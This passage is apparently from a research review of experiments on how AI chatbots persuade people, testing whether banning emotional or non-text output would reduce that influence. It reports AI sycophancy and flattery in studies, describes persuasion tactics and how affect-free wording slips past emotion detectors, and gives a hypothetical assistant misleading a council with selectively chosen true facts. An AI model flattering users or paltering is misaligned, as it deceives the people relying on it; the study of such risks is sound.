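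| Version | Instructions to the AI | People | Average fall in belief, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Argue against the belief with reasons and evidence | 333 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Facts only | Inform rather than persuade, using relevant facts and counterarguments | 127 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Concise | Persuade in as few words as possible | 137 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
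| No facts | Persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

Without facts and reasoning, the AI lost about two thirds of its effect. Some of the remaining 3.8 points may not be persuasion. In the second experiment, people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, also lowered their ratings, by 1.4 points. The no-facts AI still told people that the theory was false, which may have been enough to persuade some of them.

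In place of facts, the AI used stories and analogies and acknowledged the feelings behind the belief. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. The no-facts version was therefore close to a test of emotion without information, and it was the only version that did much worse than the baseline.

Costello and colleagues had another model rate the AI's opening messages for 16 persuasion techniques. The facts-only messages contained about as much evidence and rebuttal as the baseline messages but scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on rapport. The concise AI also kept most of its evidence and dropped most of the social material. It used half as many words as the baseline AI but made two thirds as many claims. Neither version was detectably less persuasive than the baseline. The researchers also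 presented the conversation to some people as a debate, which should make it less friendly, and those people's belief fell by 11.9 points.

Belief fell further in conversations where the opening message contained more evidence or cited more sources. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy made no clear difference. People whose belief had fallen mostly attributed the change to facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own reasons. These results are only correlations and self-reports, but they are consistent with the randomised comparisons.

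The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate role for warmth, since it could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points. The estimated difference between the facts-only version and the baseline ranges from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 4.9, so cutting most of the rapport might have reduced the AI's effect by up to a third, or not at all. The no-facts version also removed other things, including logical argument, so we can't say how much the facts alone contributed.

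The choice of topic may also favour facts, because a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, which evidence can contradict directly. A vote depends on people's values as well as their factual beliefs. Lin and colleagues ran a similar test in their election experiments, in which a chatbot had to argue for a candidate without making factual claims. Costello and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the election study, report that this restriction dramatically reduced the chatbot's persuasiveness in both Canada and Poland. Chatbots had moved opposition voters there by about 10 points, so the loss was probably large in absolute terms too. The dependence on facts therefore isn't limited to conspiracy theories.

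### Signing petitions and giving money

The outcomes so far are beliefs and preferences that people reported. Information explains much less of the effect when people have to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK. Participants exchanged written messages with an AI for about seven minutes and could then sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform or the treatment of pigs. Signing required them to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Here, an effect of one percentage point means that one more person in every hundred signed, not that agreement shifted by one point on a scale.

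Compared with a neutral conversation, the persuasive ones raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. They had smaller effects on donations. In the first experiment, people gave an average of 8p more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

Prompting the model to give information about the issue increased its effect on attitudes but not on signing. In the first experiment, this prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it raised signing by 12 percentage points, compared with 13 for the others. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt, how much people said they had learned had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in support and −0.15 with the effect on signing.

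The second experiment compared eight strategies designed to get people to act. The emotional-activation prompt told the AI to stir empathy and moral outrage with vivid imagery. Others told it to:

- have people imagine regretting it if they did nothing
- describe them as people who act on their values
- lead them through a series of growing commitments
- help them plan when, where and how they would act
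- give them facts about the issue
- give them evidence of what one person's action achieves

The eighth prompt combined all of these and left the choice to the model.

The combined prompt raised signing the most, by 23.7 pp, followed by planning (21.2 pp) and growing commitments (20.6 pp). Facts about the issue came last but still raised signing by 16.2 pp. The emotional prompt ranked between growing commitments and issue facts, so its effect was between 16.2 and 20.6 pp. It therefore beat issue facts by at most 4.4 pp and did no better than strategies that need no emotional language.

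The prompts that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that attitudes and behaviour change through different mechanisms. They may be right, but the second correlation rests on only eight prompts, whose effects on signing all lay within a 7.5-point range, so a moderate relationship would be easy to miss. But the effects on support varied more than tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, so a strong relationship should have been visible.

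Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Someone who already wants to protect trees may just need a reason to fill in the form today, rather than another fact about trees. A conversation about when and how to do it can provide that reason, which would explain why planning did well. Likewise, a system seeking a favour from a sympathetic official might not need to change the official's mind.

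Information can still help get people to act if it is about what their action would accomplish, rather than how serious the problem is. Claude raised more than the professional fundraisers using concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

Signing a petition is a minor commitment, like giving away part of a small bonus. A request for a larger commitment might depend much more on trust and feeling, or it might fail whatever the strategy.

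### What a ban on emotion would cost a persuader

For factual beliefs, the best estimate is that banning emotional output would reduce AI's persuasive effect very little. The facts-only version in *Just the Facts* lost most of its rapport but none of its measured effect, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of about a third. Removing the evidence and reasoning would reduce the effect by about two thirds.

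The *Science* experiments give no sign that leaving out stories and moral appeals makes a model less persuasive on political attitudes. The combined prompt, which let the model use them alongside facts, was at least 0.9 percentage points less persuasive than the prompt that concentrated on facts.

A ban might reduce the AI's effect on action more, but most of that effect would remain. With every strategy available, the AI raised signing by 23.7 percentage points. If a ban ruled out the emotional and regret prompts, the AI could still use planning questions such as "When will you fill in the form?", which can be asked without warmth. The effect would then fall by 2.5 points, or about a tenth. If the AI could use only facts about the issue, the effect would fall by 7.5 points, or about a third.

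The prompts behind these figures prioritized something other than emotion, but none forbade it. An AI told to give facts about child poverty can still describe a hungry child, and one that helps people plan can be warm and encouraging. Even the facts-only AI showed some rapport, though less. A real ban on emotion could therefore reduce persuasion more than these comparisons suggest. To measure the full effect, an experiment would have to reverse the no-facts test by letting the AI use facts but forbidding it to express or arouse any feeling, and none of these experiments did so.

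## Can emotion be taken out of text, and does a neutral manner persuade less?

Plain facts can frighten a reader, as in the smoke alarm message. To see what else survives a ban on emotional language, suppose a campaigner drafts this invented appeal to the board of a hospital:

> I'm begging you, don't let this happen. Little Amina is only six, and she is so brave. She clings to her mother's hand while the machine cleans her blood. Now heartless managers want to close her unit, and I can't sleep for worry. Could you live with yourselves?

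An AI that had to produce affect-free text might send this instead:

> Amina Yusuf is six and has no kidney function. She has dialysis three times a week at the Northfield unit. On 14 May, the board will vote on whether to close the unit. The nearest alternative is 140 kilometres away, and her family has no car. Without dialysis, patients like her usually die within a few weeks.

The rewriting removed:

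- the plea and the writer's distress
- the words of praise and blame ("brave", "heartless")
- the scene with the mother's hand
- the attempt to make the board feel guilty

It left several things that can still move a reader:

- a single child with a name and an age
- a death that the reader can see coming
- a date by which the reader can prevent it

The second version may well persuade the board more, since it adds the distance and the prognosis and is harder to dismiss as hysteria. The AI could remove more emotion by writing "one patient" instead of Amina's name, because people tend to help one named person more readily than a statistic, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. But it couldn't leave out the likely death without hiding something the board needs to know, so a rule strict enough to stop readers from feeling anything would also keep some of the facts from them.

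### One outbreak, two descriptions

A writer also has to choose how to describe the facts, and this choice alone can change decisions. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine an outbreak expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble, described to one group in terms of lives saved and to the other in terms of lives lost.

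| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Chose the certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Lives lost (155 students) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do | 22% |

The two rows describe the same outcomes, yet support for the certain option was 50 percentage points lower when the wording was about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal of preference among university faculty and physicians.

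They explain it with prospect theory. In this theory, people choosing under risk judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of a number of lives is its square root. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1, while a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so the certain option looks better. When the same outcomes are described as losses, 400 certain deaths weigh 20, while a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths weighs 16.3, so the gamble looks less bad. The wording changes people's choices by moving the reference point from everyone dying to everyone living.

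The descriptions may not be quite equivalent. "200 people will be saved" omits the other 400, and some readers may take it to mean at least 200, in which case part of the gap would come from a difference in meaning. Even so, the restriction would hardly be more effective, because a persuader could exploit the ambiguity just as easily in equally neutral prose.

More information might weaken the framing effect. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, note that researchers have replicated the effect many times, usually with short descriptions. In their experiment, 198 students could open up to four cards with details about the options before choosing. When students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 19 points less often in the loss scenarios than in the gain scenarios. When they opened more, there was no clear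 difference. But the students decided how many cards to open, and the gain and loss scenarios covered different topics, so the cards may not have caused the change.

The same study found that language models are susceptible too. Without cards, six models chose the safe option 27 to 79 points less often when the wording was about losses. The models had to answer without a reasoning step, and Chandramouli and Gernand cite other work in which reasoning models were not sensitive to the frame. Where a model is sensitive, a user who asks about losses could get different advice from one who asks about gains, even though nobody tried to persuade either of them.

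Frames can also work when a chatbot delivers them. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), a chatbot raised the share of people choosing one college in a scenario about jobs from 53% to 70% by presenting that college as the status quo. The same technique had no significant effect in a scenario about options with different levels of risk.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of linking facts to people's values. Its chatbots gave 336 Americans the same accurate information about defence spending, but one emphasised domestic priorities such as education and healthcare, one argued for higher spending, and one stayed neutral. The two slanted chatbots moved people's budget preferences in opposite directions. Some people moved against the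 slant, however, with about a third of conservatives resisting the chatbot that favoured cuts and more than half of liberals resisting the one that favoured increases. These shares are rough because the study was exploratory and lost about a third of its recruits before the analysis.

### What an emotion detector can see

To enforce emotion-free output, a developer would need software that recognises emotion in text. The simplest tools, such as Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which psychologists often use, count words from lists that indicate, for example, anxiety or positive tone. Sentiment classifiers rate a passage as positive, negative or neutral, and emotion classifiers assign labels such as joy, anger or fear. Developers usually train both kinds of classifier on examples that people have labelled. All these tools mostly measure the feeling that a text expresses, which can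 differ from the feeling it causes. The rewritten appeal about Amina contains almost no emotion words, so a word count would find little emotion in it even if it moved readers.

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of a GPT-4o chatbot that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. Four "rational" versions used statistics and research, and four "emotional" versions used personal stories and raw grief or joy. The versions also differed in how optimistic and how authoritative they were. The rational chatbots used far fewer emotion words, with a correlation of −0.94 between rational style and words in LIWC's "affect" category.

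When 193 people tried to identify the styles, most recognised the optimistic rational chatbots as rational, but only 49% and 38% did so for the two pessimistic rational chatbots. The other readers called them emotional or weren't sure. The researchers, who had told the pessimistic chatbots to focus on loss and death and never mention hope, suggest that readers may find pessimism itself emotional. Each chatbot had only about two dozen judges, but the result fits the point of the Amina example, that statistics about dying animals can be an emotional appeal.

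Detectors can also block text they should allow. A strict word filter could block a factual news report of a murder, or a doctor's "I'm sorry" before a diagnosis. A classifier trained on readers' reactions might do better, but it would have to predict how a particular reader will react. The parent of a child on dialysis will react to Amina's case differently from an accountant looking for savings.

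### Does a warmer chatbot persuade more?

Few experiments change a chatbot's warmth while keeping its arguments the same. In ordinary comparisons with human persuaders, both differ at once. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader, used more long words and gave more practical help, such as naming vegan brands. It also agreed with people more often and used more pleasantries. Any of these differences might have made it persuasive.

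Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) came closer to isolating warmth in *Personalized to Persuade*. They told 407 people in the UK about an imaginary city where experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They did both again after questioning an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The assistant used the same prewritten arguments with everyone, but in some conditions it was warm, opening with praise such as "Great question" and adding emojis. In some, it explained its points in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

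The plain assistant, neither warm nor tailored, reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone or tailoring alone made this effect about 7 points smaller, but the assistant that was both warm and tailored reduced confidence about as much as the plain one. The differences between the assistants didn't detectably affect what people decided. In every condition, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

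Yazan and colleagues suggest that people who want an accurate answer may prefer a source that seems cold but competent, and that praise may look like an attempt to persuade. They did not test these explanations. The finding is also uncertain, because the warm replies were easier to read, and the effect of warmth alone was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for length and readability. People also rated the plain assistant's warmth above the midpoint of the scale, so the experiment compared ordinary chatbot politeness with a more effusive version. It did not test replies without that politeness.

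Two donation studies also give little support to the idea that persuasion depends on a humanlike or emotional manner. In the main experiment by Genç and colleagues, 360 people talked to one of the eight wildlife chatbots for three minutes, then divided a virtual €10 between its charity and one they already preferred. The chatbot's overall personality had no significant effect on how much they gave. *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024) found that humanlike cues did not make people more willing to donate, and suggests that a chatbot with no persona, making logical appeals, may be better suited to asking for donations. Both studies measured hypothetical or virtual giving, which may be less sensitive to emotion than giving away one's own money.

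A chatbot also doesn't have to be unusually likeable to influence people. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants talked to both a control chatbot and one designed to shift their moral judgements, and rated the two about equally likeable and convincing. A group this size could have been too small to reveal a slight difference, but someone monitoring users' ratings would have had little reason to suspect the persuasive chatbot.

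### People argue less with a machine

A neutral manner could even increase a system's influence if people resist machines less than they resist other people. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino ran with a colleague, Jung, in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another participant and some to an AI. A language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to argue against the participant's initial view.

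People who thought they were talking to an AI changed their minds more and argued back less. They openly disagreed less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino thinks this explains the persuasion, because people who defend a view think of new reasons for it, which strengthens their belief. They make that effort with another person because they might win the argument. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade, and many described its position as hard-coded.

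The researchers tested this explanation by telling participants that the AI could be persuaded, or by giving them the goal of persuading their partner. In both cases, participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when participants instead received a single message that they couldn't answer, which makes sense if the advantage came from their failure to argue.

The experiments varied what people believed about their partner but not its manner, so they don't directly test emotion-free output. A flat, impersonal manner could still plausibly have a similar effect, because it may make a chatbot seem fixed and not worth arguing with. People are more inclined to treat a chatbot as someone who might change its mind if it shows feelings and seems to respond to them. But most users already know they are talking to a machine, so removing emotion might add only a little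 to this effect.

Perceived objectivity could have a similar effect. People may listen to a machine because they assume it has no stake in a dispute. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which everyone read the same message against their own view on an issue such as vaccination. People who thought an AI had written it were more receptive, more willing to share it, and less hostile towards the other side. These were one-way messages, the format in which Tomaino found no advantage for AI, so reluctance to argue can't be the whole explanation unless people also argue silently with what they read.

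Reason magazine reports that in a debate experiment with GPT-4, people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. The researchers speculate that losing to a machine hurts people's pride less. But the experiment did not randomly assign these beliefs, and people who found the arguments unusually good may have concluded that an AI was making them.

Other evidence suggests that the source doesn't always matter. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by similar amounts whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. The AI label may have given no advantage because an expert is a stronger comparison than a fellow participant with views on exercise. The source may also matter less when a discussion is about evidence rather than taste. Any advantage AI now has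 could also fade. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* points out that AI messages may lose influence if public trust in AI falls, as messages from experts have in polarised debates.

### When a cold manner costs influence

A cold system might instead lose its readers' trust or attention. Genç and colleagues found that people donated more when they trusted the chatbot more, thought it more competent, and felt more empathy for the cause. But their pessimistic chatbots, which people trusted less, tended to raise more money than the optimistic ones. An unpleasant tone can evidently reduce trust without reducing donations, at least in a three-minute conversation.

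A sympathetic manner most clearly benefits people's relations with their opponents. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots argue against the most polarised political views of 1,035 Americans. Those views became less extreme in both experiments. When the chatbot practised active listening, people also felt less hostile towards political opponents and were more willing to talk again with a person or AI who disagreed with them. A colder chatbot could therefore still change someone's view but get fewer chances to do so again.

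Experiments with paid participants tend to hide this drawback. Yazan and colleagues kept people in the conversation until they had asked every question on a list and a set time had passed. Someone with an idle question might abandon a curt chatbot after one reply, but an engineer who needs to fix a fault or an official who has to read a briefing before a meeting would probably keep reading.

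## What do voice, video and a lasting relationship add to text?

Nearly all the AI experiments so far used a single written conversation between a person and an AI with no prior contact. They therefore don't rule out the best argument for the restriction, which is that AI may be less persuasive in text than in other forms. A system with a voice, a face and months of acquaintance with the user might be much more dangerous. If so, confining AI to text now would prevent most of the future harm.

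### Why tests in text might understate the risk

A good salesperson who sees a customer frown at the price starts talking about monthly payments. A chatbot that receives only typed words misses almost all such reactions. A system with voice and video could hear someone hesitate, and could use a camera to track their gaze, pupils, fleeting expressions and even their pulse. It could try an argument, see the person's reaction within a second or two, and adjust its words, tone of voice and avatar's expression. Over many conversations, it could also learn what works on that particular person.

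None of the experiments described below tested such a system, so small effects from today's voices and avatars don't refute the argument. The argument also gives people a reason to be careful early, because someone who gets used to confiding in a harmless voice assistant will probably keep confiding when a much more persuasive one replaces it.

But much of this argument is about what the system takes in, and the text-only restriction limits only what it puts out. An AI that watched a reader through a laptop camera and replied in plain text would comply with the restriction and still get the feedback. Stopping that would take a separate limit on cameras and microphones. The restriction does remove the AI's voice and face, and experiments can give some idea of how much these add to persuasion.

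### The same message as a video and as a transcript

A fair test of video has to keep the words the same. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested 72 short clips, either professional political ads or popular YouTube videos about COVID-19, on 7,609 Americans. For each message, participants watched the clip, read a transcript that also described the visuals, or saw nothing.

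In the first experiment, the transcripts raised agreement with the message by 0.07 standard deviations compared with seeing nothing, and video added another 0.08. In the second, the transcripts raised it by 0.14 and video added 0.11. If scores on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, video's advantage would be 2 or 3 points.

That is small in absolute terms, as the paper's title says, but it roughly doubled the effect of the text. For messages like these, a text-only rule would remove about half of the persuasion. How much it would reduce a chatbot's persuasion depends on whether a voice and face add a fixed amount to the effect of text or multiply it. AI moved people by about 13 points in the written contests with experts. If video added 3 points to that, the rule would remove less than a fifth of the total, but if video doubled it, the rule would remove half. Recorded clips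 can't settle this because they don't respond to the viewer.

Wittenberg and colleagues suspect that their experiments overstate video's advantage because they compared it with transcripts, which are a clumsy form of written persuasion. Someone trying to persuade in writing would produce something better, as chatbots do.

Video had a larger advantage over text when people judged whether an event had really happened (0.26 and 0.28 standard deviations). Footage of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college makes viewers more confident that he said it, but only slightly more supportive of free college. Across all the messages, video's largest advantage on attitudes was smaller than its smallest advantage on belief in the event. The experiments did not test deepfakes, but the results suggest that fabricated video is more dangerous as false evidence than as a more persuasive way to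 make an argument.

### A face that listens

If reading the listener is so valuable, people who listen well should persuade better. A 2025 field experiment, *Listen for a change?*, tested this by having professional canvassers discuss unauthorised immigration with 1,485 Americans in video conversations of about ten minutes. The researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether they practised high-quality, nonjudgmental listening.

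The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and these effects lasted at least five weeks. Listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and made them think more about what they heard, but the story was just as effective without listening.

This result is some evidence against the fear of a responsive avatar, which would imitate the same kind of attention. But an avatar could also scan a person's face for weak points and change its pitch to suit, which a canvasser who listens without judging doesn't do. Everyone in the experiment talked by video, so it can't show whether seeing the canvasser mattered. A text-only system could have typed the story.

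### Talking to an AI aloud

In 2024, before releasing GPT-4o's full voice features, OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as low for voice and just inside "medium" for text. The two tests used different methods, and each compared the AI with human persuasion in the same medium, so the ratings don't show that text was more persuasive than voice. They are mainly of historical interest now that OpenAI has retired the model.

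Later experiments confirm that AI can persuade people in speech. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had gone too far or not far enough, or gave it no position, but they never told it to persuade anyone.

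On a scale from 0 to 10, the "not far enough" version moved people 0.96 points in its direction, and the "too far" version moved them 0.38 points towards "too far". Even the version with no assigned position moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". GPT-4o flattered people or avoided challenging them in about nine conversations out of ten. Those conversations felt more persuasive but were not associated with larger changes of opinion. But so few conversations lacked both behaviours that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

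Frantzi and colleagues had no text group, so their results can't show what the voice added. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller test with the same limitation. Twenty-four people had a spoken conversation with GPT-5, and their beliefs moved significantly further than those of a control group that seems to have had only about nine members.

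The sample is too small to show whether speech persuades better or worse than text, though it can show that spoken AI persuades people at all. The study's comparable text group had 32 people. With groups of this size, a comparison would reliably detect only differences of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more, roughly seven times the larger of the two video advantages that Wittenberg and colleagues found for attitudes. Participants also saw a transcript on the screen, so they were reading as well as listening. Software converted their speech to text for GPT-5, so the model received no information about their tone of voice.

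### Avatars against a chatbot

*Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. The researchers randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups talked aloud with an animated avatar: a beluga whale, a simulated Greta Thunberg, a simulated Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth typed to an ordinary chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. The conversations were about sustainability and lasted at least five minutes.

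Before and after, participants chose between two equally priced products in each of four categories, such as shampoo and snacks. One product in each pair had less packaging. The table shows how far each group's later scores differed from those of people who had no conversation, adjusted for starting scores and background. Asterisks mark differences that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

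| Conversation partner | Low-packaging choices (0–4) | Environmental attitudes (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Unnamed woman | +0.40* | +0.06 |
| Emma Watson | +0.48* | +0.14 |
| Beluga whale | +0.49* | +0.36* |
| Greta Thunberg | +0.61* | +0.22 |

The avatar of an unnamed woman and the text chatbot had the same facts and the same neutral manner, so comparing them comes closest to testing the text-only restriction. Out of four choices, people who talked to the avatar made on average 0.40 more low-packaging choices than people who used the text chatbot (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67). The two groups' attitudes did not clearly differ.

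This is evidence that a voice and face can add to the persuasive effect of text, but it doesn't show which of them matters, or whether the difference came from participants speaking instead of typing. The choices were also hypothetical, and no group differed from the control group in how much it pledged to climate causes or in its beliefs about climate change.

The text chatbot was also a weak baseline. Chatbots in other experiments have shifted people's views a lot through text, but this one had no effect, probably because it offered little evidence. It could bring up one comparison between refills and other packaging, and otherwise gave figures only when asked. The experiment therefore shows that an avatar can be more persuasive than a casual text chat, but its advantage over a written argument full of facts could be much smaller.

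Still, the unnamed avatar changed what people chose but not what they thought. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar split in their petition experiments. A voice and face may affect on-the-spot decisions more than opinions, but one shopping task is weak evidence for that.

The beluga changed attitudes by 0.31 points more than the unnamed woman did. Both had a voice and a face, so the difference must come from the character and what it said. The beluga spoke warmly, in the first person, about what was happening to its Arctic home. A chatbot could type the same speech, so of the two restrictions, only the ban on emotional content would block it.

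Two months later, 287 participants returned, and only the beluga group still chose low-packaging products significantly more often than the control group. But some of its members had talked to the beluga again in the meantime, and the beluga did not clearly outperform every other avatar.

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn review earlier comparisons, which had mixed results. In an immersive experiment, an embodied agent gave people a stronger sense of presence but did not reliably lead them to choose healthier snacks. Text, voice and avatar versions of Future You, a chatbot that plays the user's older self, had similar effects.

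Speech may even reduce an AI's influence. In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, Jain and Wang (2026) analysed 957 debates between students and an AI and found that the spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than the typed ones. They did not report whether anyone changed their mind, but if AI persuades by making many factual claims, repetition leaves less room for those claims.

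### A month of conversation

A relationship takes time to form, so single-session experiments can't measure its influence. Hackenburg and colleagues note that text messages can be unusually effective when they come from someone the reader knows, which is good reason to expect a relationship to have some influence.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled test of this kind in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They asked 2,028 UK adults to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one session. The AI was a version of Llama 3.1, which produces only text, so any attachment formed without a voice or a face.

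The researchers used a steering vector to control how relationship-seeking the model was. A steering vector is a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait, or subtracted to weaken it. Relationship-seeking included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. The five versions of the model ranged from very cold and formal to very warm. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or UK politics.

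After a month, people who had talked to the warm versions were more attached than those who had talked to the cold ones. On 0–100 scales, they:

- felt 10.3 points better understood
- were 6.0 points sadder when the week's conversations ended
- were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future
- relied on the AI 2.7 points more

Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, and the warmest version put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

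At the end, participants could finish immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, for no extra pay. Of those who had used it for a month, 44% said goodbye, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had used it once. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the long or short study, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The trial also found that after a month, users of the warm versions gave ratings 4.9 points higher on whether AI is really conscious and has feelings. After a single session, the difference was only 0.9 points and could easily have been due to chance. Repeated contact can evidently change a belief that one conversation does not, and this is the belief that worries Suleyman. But an AI that simulates emotion and claims to have life experiences is itself misleading evidence about AI consciousness, so the result doesn't show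 that the same users would accept its views on tax or vaccines.

Whether attachment makes people easier to persuade in general is still unclear. Kirk and colleagues also had participants discuss moral dilemmas and a charity donation with the AI each week, but left those results for a separate paper.

Other results suggest that a cold system would keep much of its influence over people. In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more. They rated the two about equally helpful throughout. Discussing emotional matters instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, a larger effect than warmth had.

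People were also willing to confide in any version. Their comfort with sharing personal thoughts averaged 68 out of 100, and warmth added only 2.5 points. A cold system could therefore learn nearly as much about its users' worries as a warm one, and a persuader can use that knowledge in any tone.

### Which harms would shrink

The text-only restriction would help most against impersonation by voice or video. A system limited to text can't phone a father in his daughter's voice or fake a video of a minister resigning. Wittenberg and colleagues found that video was better than text at convincing people that an event took place, which suggests that this protection is worth having. The protection would fail if the system could send its text to a separate speech or video generator. Written impersonation, such as an email that appears to come from the father's bank, would remain possible.

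Restricting output to text would not by itself prevent dependence, because people in the month-long trial became attached to a text-only system. The ban on displays of feeling would help more. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person will come to miss the AI more while liking it less. The figure is one in 11 when people who discuss their emotional lives with the warm version are compared with people who discuss politics with the cold one. These risks are modest for an individual, but among hundreds of millions of users they would affect millions. The ban would probably also slow the spread of the belief that AI is conscious.

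It might also make answers more honest. When Kirk and colleagues tested the model on standard questions, its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. Both settings were more extreme than any used in the trial.

The restriction would do much less to reduce the risk from an assistant that people rely on because it is useful, since daily use gives it hundreds of chances to influence them even if it shows no emotion.

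## Can a system mislead while saying only true things?

An assistant could be unemotional, useful and accurate in every sentence and still lead people to the wrong conclusion, because it has to choose which true things to mention. Selective truthful argument means arguing for a conclusion with true statements chosen because they favour it. Lawyers do this openly, and it need not mislead a jury that hears both sides. Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, the seller of an unreliable car palters by answering a question about breakdowns with "It started first time this morning."

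*RCMN* (2026), a scheme for classifying misleading public messages, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence supports, whether or not the message's statements are true. Strong emotion can widen that gap, but so can missing context, and banning emotion would not restore that context.

### Ten jobs out of a hundred

Suppose a town council wants to know whether a building contractor is reliable. Reliable contractors finish 60% of their jobs on time and unreliable ones 40%, and the council initially thinks this contractor is equally likely to be either. Each job finished on time multiplies the odds that the contractor is reliable by 1.5 (60 divided by 40), and each late job divides them by 1.5. The contractor has done 100 jobs, 40 on time and 60 late.

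The council asks an AI assistant about the contractor, and the assistant's operator wants the contractor to get the work. The assistant lists ten jobs that the contractor finished on time. If the council takes these as a fair sample, it multiplies even odds by 1.5 for each job and gets about 58 to 1, a 98% probability that the contractor is reliable. In the full record, the 40 punctual jobs cancel out 40 of the late ones. The remaining 20 late jobs bring the odds down to about 1 to 3,300, a probability of 0.03%.

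Both figures assume that the jobs are independent evidence. If one bad winter delayed 30 of them, the full record would be less damning. But the list would still support the wrong conclusion, even if it contained only addresses and dates.

A council that knows the assistant picked the jobs should compare how likely the assistant was to find ten punctual ones if the contractor were reliable with how likely it was if the contractor were unreliable. The comparison depends on how many jobs there were to choose from. The table assumes that the assistant always shows ten punctual jobs if it can.

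| Jobs to choose from | Chance of finding ten on time, if reliable | Chance of finding ten on time, if unreliable | Probability of reliability after seeing the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.01% | 98% |
| 20 | 87% | 24% | 78% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 82% | 55% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 50% |

With 100 jobs to choose from, the assistant could find ten punctual ones for almost any contractor, so the list is worthless as evidence and the council should stay at 50%. Suspicion keeps the council from wrongly believing 98%, but 50% is still far from the 0.03% it would reach if it knew about the late jobs.

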